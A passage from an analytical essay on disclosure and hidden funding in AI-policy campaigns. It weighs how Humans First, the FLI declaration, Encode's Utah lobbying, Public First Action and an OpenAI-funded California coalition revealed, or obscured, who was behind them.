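| Utah lobbying | Fiefia sponsored the bill; who drafted it unknown | Lobbyists registered, Encode endorsed openly | Yes, before the donation | None shown | Fiefia probably; voters who got texts unknown | Unknown |
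| Public First Action | Carson and Stewart lead it; donors' influence unknown | Anthropic's gifts published, most others unsaid | Yes for Bores and Wiener; many candidates unknown | "Big Tech" slogan misleading | Most donors' names hidden from candidates too | Industry super PAC names donors, its non-profit doesn't |
| OpenAI-funded coalition | OpenAI's lawyers formed it | On state record, unsaid in emails and on website | Common Sense Media yes; OpenAI had opposed a similar bill | Apparently, on legislators' role | Several did not | Unknown |

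For Humans First, the hardest cell to fill in is how the link came out, because different people answered different questions. Its organisers told reporters about the Center for AI Safety in March. Kremer later told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that "there's nothing further from the truth" than the idea that it was behind her team. She also acknowledged the unpaid loan from the centre, refusing only to say how large it was, so her denial didn't cover the whole accusation. The fairest entry for the link is therefore "admitted when asked", with the amount still withheld.

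It is difficult to say what partners in the declaration needed to know. The guests in New Orleans knew that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited them, so the secrecy about other guests did not hide the sponsor. A union official might still have wanted to know who else would be in the room before accepting. FLI's page for the declaration now lists 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals, including Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Similarly, a union that signed early to stand up to Big Tech could not have known that he would be on the same list. This is a normal risk of an open petition, and it is much less serious than not knowing who runs the campaign.

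The difficult part of the Utah case is that Doug Fiefia's view on AI came before Encode's donation, but perhaps not before his first contact with advocates. He opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws months before the donation, at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Earlier that year he had sponsored a Utah law giving social-media users more control over their data, so he was already willing to regulate technology companies. The particular idea of public safety plans for AI models may still have come from the advocates. Early drafts of his bill and his correspondence about it would help show whether it did, but legislatures often keep such papers private.

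It is unclear whether Anthropic influences Public First Action's decisions. Molly White, who tracks election spending by AI companies, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The pattern fits her description, but people with no stake in that competition could make the same choices. The cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen launched his own super PAC, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores, whom Public First also backed. Axios reported that employees of both Adobe and Anthropic had given to Public First's Republican committee.

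A better test would be whether Public First campaigns for a bill that fits its stated aims but that Anthropic opposes. If it did, that would be good evidence of independence. If it stayed silent on several such bills, Anthropic's influence would become a more likely explanation. Silence on one bill would prove little, because the group might have thought the bill could not pass.

The hardest question about OpenAI's coalition is whether its emails made a false statement. They described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". Common Sense Media had written the ballot measure, so the phrase was defensible if "the initiative" meant the measure. If it meant the committee behind the emails, the phrase was wrong, because the committee's legal name identified OpenAI as a sponsor. A small charity would probably have thought that Common Sense Media was running the campaign. The emails' claim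 to be working with particular state assembly members seems harder to defend, because it was false under either meaning if those members' accounts are accurate.

Zukas reports that Tom Lyon, who researches companies' influence on politics at the University of Michigan, said the coalition's website fits the "classic definition of astroturfing". KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar child-safety bill in the previous session. Some child-safety groups therefore had reason to distrust the company, which makes an innocent oversight less likely.

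OpenAI also attached its name to the measure elsewhere. It announced its support in January, a month before the emails went out. In an August letter to California's governor about a later bill on companion chatbots, OpenAI (2026) cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The letter is weak evidence because the press had already exposed the company's role, so there was little left to hide. The January announcement is stronger evidence. It suggests that someone chose to leave OpenAI's name out of the February emails, although only the people who wrote them could say who.
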